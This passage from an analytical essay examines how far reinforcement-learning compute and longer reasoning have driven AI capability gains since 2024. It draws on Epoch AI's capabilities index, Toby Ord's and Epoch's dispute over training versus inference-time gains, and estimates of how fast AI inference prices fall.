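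Epoch correctly predicted that OpenAI would do this with GPT-6, and that the model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. OpenAI's launch announcement gives no FLOP count, but as a rough guide, 100,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) running at 30% of their peak would perform about 2.6e24 FLOP a day and pass 1e26 in 39 days. Newer chips would need less time.

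How much of that was RL is unknown. OpenAI credits Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without giving RL's share. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) described the labs as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute, but that part of their analysis doesn't give a share either. Cursor, a smaller developer that specializes in coding, disclosed that the RL stage of its model Composer 1.5 took more compute than the pre-training of the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The article concludes that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the frontier labs generally, but Cursor's example is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

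Even without those figures, it's clear that the growth rate of early 2025 can't have lasted. If o3 used 6e24 FLOP of reasoning training in April 2025, tenfold growth every four months would have brought models to 6e28 FLOP by August 2026, enough to keep 100,000 H100s busy for more than sixty years. Josh You was right that growth had to slow. It is still uncertain when it slowed at each company and how fast reasoning training is growing now.

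Overall compute budgets give some idea of the growth in reasoning training. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by You's later estimate for Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These rates are close to the one at which You expected that growth to settle.

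### Whether capabilities slowed

Individual benchmarks are a poor way to track progress over several years, because models go from failing a test to scoring nearly perfectly, after which the test can't measure further improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), launched in October 2025, is meant to avoid this problem. It combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks (Epoch AI, 2026).

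Such an index has to estimate how able the models are and how hard the tests are at the same time. A related mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does it with the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model has even odds on a question when θ equals b. Two models can then share a scale without having taken all the same tests, provided that enough results overlap. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of 14 points a year means something only in comparison with other periods.

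When You's forecast came out, o3 had the highest score in Epoch AI's data, 147.1. A year later GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.7, almost 15 points more. The record had risen faster the year before, by 18 points from GPT-4o's 128.8, partly because the arrival of reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose at a nearly steady rate of about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. On this measure, the slowdown in performance that You thought possible had not happened by mid-2026.

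No model had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5 by September 1, 2026, when the data end. The pause is too short to mean much, since o1 held the record for longer. GPT-6 Astra came out two days after the cutoff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November, but Epoch changed its statistical method that month, so the new scores may not be exactly comparable with the old ones.

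Scores for individual models show that training compute and capability are only loosely related. Despite its extra RL, Grok 4 scored 146.9, no better than o3 three months earlier. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

The dates don't fit neatly with the idea that reasoning training caused the acceleration. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024, five months before o1 came out. April 2024 is only an approximate date, because the method looks for a single point at which the trend changes, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

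Progress also shows some sign of having sped up among models without reasoning training. Their highest score rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, but a difference that large suggests that something other than reasoning training was also improving.

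To determine the shape of the trend, Epoch AI's April 2026 report fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The report does not identify a single cause. Developers began to use more RL and to let models think for longer within the same few months, and Toby Ord attributes most of the gains to the longer thinking.

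The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and the acceleration may be weaker in work that is harder to grade.

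## Whether the gains come from training or from longer thinking, and what they cost

Developers increased RL training and thinking time together, but only longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. Two Epoch AI analysts and Toby Ord examined the same test results and disagreed about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from longer thinking.

### The compute-equivalent gain

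In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in three steps:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-curve from pre-training compute to benchmark score.
2. Read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
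3. Divide by the compute that went into the base model, the one from which the reasoning model was probably developed.

Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, through pre-training alone would have taken about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute, or about 2.7e26 FLOP if GPT-4o took 3e25. Ho and Berg thought that o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Other model pairs and two mathematics benchmarks gave broadly similar multiples, between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

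Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection, but it raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. Ho and Berg suspect that developers find it harder to train for tasks without a clear right answer, though they point out that reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on one test of creative, open-ended answers. Because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, the share of real work that gained nothing is probably higher than 10%.

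To separate the effects of training and longer thinking, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It assumed that this model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Under that assumption, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and the further improvement with extended thinking turned on measures the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

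Ho and Berg had doubts about the model pairs because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may contain improvements other than reasoning training. Better pre-training methods could also distort the fitted curve, probably making the gain from reasoning look too small. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain that they credited to training in the even split came from longer answers.

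### Ord's reading of the same data

In October 2025, Ord used the token counts to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a straight line through them. He measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below the line at its own token count. That gap is the gain from training when both models write the same number of tokens, and the rise along the line is the gain from writing more.

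| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, the full gain took up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord concedes that the straight line exaggerates the share of the gain that comes from length on Mock AIME, where the base model scored close to zero. But he still found a much smaller gain from training than from length when he used S-curves.

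The token correction improves on Ho and Berg's method. But the two analyses disagree partly because Ord divides up percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide up a multiple of compute. There is also no unique way to divide a gain that needs both training and longer thinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so without the training, most of the gain from length would have disappeared too. Ord's percentages measure the share of the improvement that a company must pay for again with each answer, not the share that would have happened without RL.

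For a company's finances, though, the share of the gains that comes from longer thinking matters most, because the company pays for it with every answer. Ord estimates that the first round of reasoning training raised total training costs by only about 1%, while reaching the best scores made each answer cost about 30 times as much.

### What OpenAI's o1 chart implies

The Claude data cover only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the effect of further RL from a two-panel chart that OpenAI published when it launched o1. The panels plot accuracy on the AIME competition against RL compute and inference compute. With a hundredfold increase in compute, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% for inference, but only from about 33% to 66% for RL.

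If the trend is a straight line, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times more RL compute. RL adds 33 points over two orders of magnitude of compute, or 16.5 points for each, so a rise of 60 points needs 60 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 3.6 orders of magnitude.

A logistic S-curve is more realistic, since accuracy has to stay between 0% and 100%. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Going from one third to two thirds changes the odds from 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. Going from 20% to 80% changes them from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, or 4 × 4. This requires the hundredfold increase in compute twice, for a total of 10,000 times as much. Ord reached the same figure by observing that the RL line is about half as steep as the inference line.

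Small errors in reading the chart change the result a lot. The logistic estimate falls to about 1,900 if the RL panel runs from 30% to 70%, and rises to about 30,000 if it runs from 35% to 65%.

Ord's best check is the training curve from OpenAI's o3 launch, where accuracy on another version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases by four orders of magnitude. The same two calculations give about 7,000 with a straight line and 4,500 with a logistic curve. He also found that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, could match o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI had not published GPT-5's RL compute and had changed other things about the model.

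A possible reason for the poor returns is that solutions grow longer during RL, so each training step takes more compute than the last. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps.

Ord then extended the estimate to a whole GPT generation, an improvement that once came from 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier research had equated this with roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, he concluded that it would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. That figure is much less certain than the 10,000-fold one, because it would drop to about 30,000 if RL needed only one and a half times as many orders of magnitude. Either increase would be far out of reach once RL can grow only as fast as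 total training compute. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended.

### Epoch's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain responded to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Denain accepts much of Ord's argument. If a model can solve a task by thinking longer, that is often a more efficient use of compute than more RL. RL also makes new tasks possible, but largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs, which cost money every time.

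Denain first disagrees with Ord about the slope. The evidence consists of a few points read off charts, and outsiders don't know the details of the training that produced them. Denain also objects that the axes have no numbers, but Ord had by then found a labelled version that confirmed the hundredfold range. Better algorithms can make the curve steeper. In one comparison, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm. Doubling the slope halves the orders of magnitude needed, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100, the same as for inference.

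That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope isn't fixed. Denain adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. This is plausible, and better training problems have probably helped since then, but the reply includes no RL curve from a newer frontier model.

Denain also argues that the added cost of longer thinking is temporary. Developers can train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones (distillation). They can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Chips and the software that runs models improve too. Denain estimates very roughly that these changes together cut the cost of reaching a given capability 5–10-fold each year.

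Denain's example is a score of about 27% on the original version of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach it with high reasoning effort. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on its low setting. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so reaching the score was about three times cheaper. That drop over eight months is equivalent to becoming about 5 times cheaper in a year (3^(12/8)), which is the bottom of Denain's range.

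How fast prices fall makes a large difference over time. Suppose it costs $50,000 to have the first capable AI do some job. After two years, the price would be $500 if it fell tenfold a year and $2,000 if it fell fivefold a year.

Denain gives reasons to expect less than this in practice. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest, and they seem more brittle, so a benchmark can make a cheap model look like a full replacement for an expensive one. Models below some minimum size also probably can't be capable general agents, however good their training.

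Even if Denain's 5–10-fold figure is right, it addresses only part of Ord's argument, because it concerns capabilities that already exist and Ord is worried about the cost of pushing capabilities further. If every new advance needs ten times as much thinking, developers can use up the savings as fast as they gain them.

### Higher ceilings and larger tasks

Another objection to Ord is that RL raises the performance level at which more inference stops helping. Even with unlimited time to think, an older model levels off below a newer one. On problems above the older model's limit, no amount of inference can replace the missing training, so Ord's exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 is meaningless there. His estimate applies to the middle of the performance curve, where both kinds of scaling still work.

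An experiment on smaller models suggests that RL can either raise or lower the share of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two open models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. They compared the trained models with the originals on single-attempt accuracy and on the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that RL raised single-attempt accuracy and lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

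RL reduced the average number of methods the Qwen model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original might have found some of these methods with more attempts, so they aren't necessarily new abilities. Cheng and colleagues attribute the results to a change in how often the model chooses each method, which can raise or lower the ceiling without adding new methods. But the experiment was based on many separate attempts, and a single long chain of thought may behave differently.

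Cheng and colleagues also derive conditions under which scores follow approximately a straight line or an S-curve in the logarithm of RL compute, which gives both of the calculations above some theoretical support. But when they fitted such curves to part of a training run, the accuracy of the predictions for the rest varied with the training problems and the subject. Ord's extrapolation covers several more orders of magnitude, so it should be treated with at least as much caution.

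In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that a model can cost more to run because it thinks more about the same task or because it takes on a larger one. Greenblatt proposes measuring the cost as a fraction of what a human would charge. If a model does a $100 job for $2 and its successor does a $1,000 job for $20, the cost is ten times higher but still 2% of the human price. Greenblatt would count this as a more capable model doing more work. If the successor needed $200 for the $1,000 job, the fraction would rise to 20%, and further progress of that kind would soon make the AI as expensive as a person.

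Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, since the essay's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. One could test it by checking whether the cost of models' work grew faster than the length of the tasks they could complete.

The distinction weakens Ord's argument most for business use, where a larger finished task is worth more to the customer. It weakens the argument less for chatbot subscribers who want better answers to questions of the same size, because more thinking then only raises the cost per question.

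A controlled test confirms that larger tasks take more tokens, but found no sign that larger models need fewer. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five DeepSeek models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, simple problems of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the lists grew. The length scale of this decline, which is longer when accuracy falls more slowly, was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, and it grew by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of model size. The number of tokens in correct answers rose with list length in much the same way for all five models.

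In Greenblatt's terms, the bigger models could do larger tasks without using tokens more efficiently. This may be partly because DeepSeek trained all five to reason by imitating the same model, R1. Still, it suggests that the savings Denain describes have to come from better training or cheaper tokens, because making models bigger may not be enough.

### How fast the price has fallen

In September 2026, Epoch published the more rigorous analysis of prices that Denain had promised. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, faster than Denain's rough range. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) independently estimated a fall of 5–10-fold a year.

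How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how new the capability is. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that prices fell 16–19-fold a year for mathematics and 7–10-fold for game-based puzzles. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66% a quarter, and two years later were falling by 32% a quarter. At the initial rate, a result that costs $100 at launch costs about $12 six months later. This is good evidence for Denain's view that high launch prices are temporary, although Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early fall may come from companies losing the power to charge a premium.

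In their most striking example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. (They call the earlier model o3 but give the release date of the smaller o3-mini.) Costs fell less steadily on harder problems. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

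*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in the quality-adjusted list price per token, of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or a factor of only 1.7 a year. The two results are compatible because Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A customer who needs only last year's ability can switch to a small, cheap model and save a great deal.

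Zhu observes that new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so a customer who always wants the best model gets more ability for a similar price per token. Whether a finished task then costs more or less depends on how many tokens the new model uses, which is what worries Ord. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task. But the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so Zhu says they can't be used to test Epoch's 13-fold figure.
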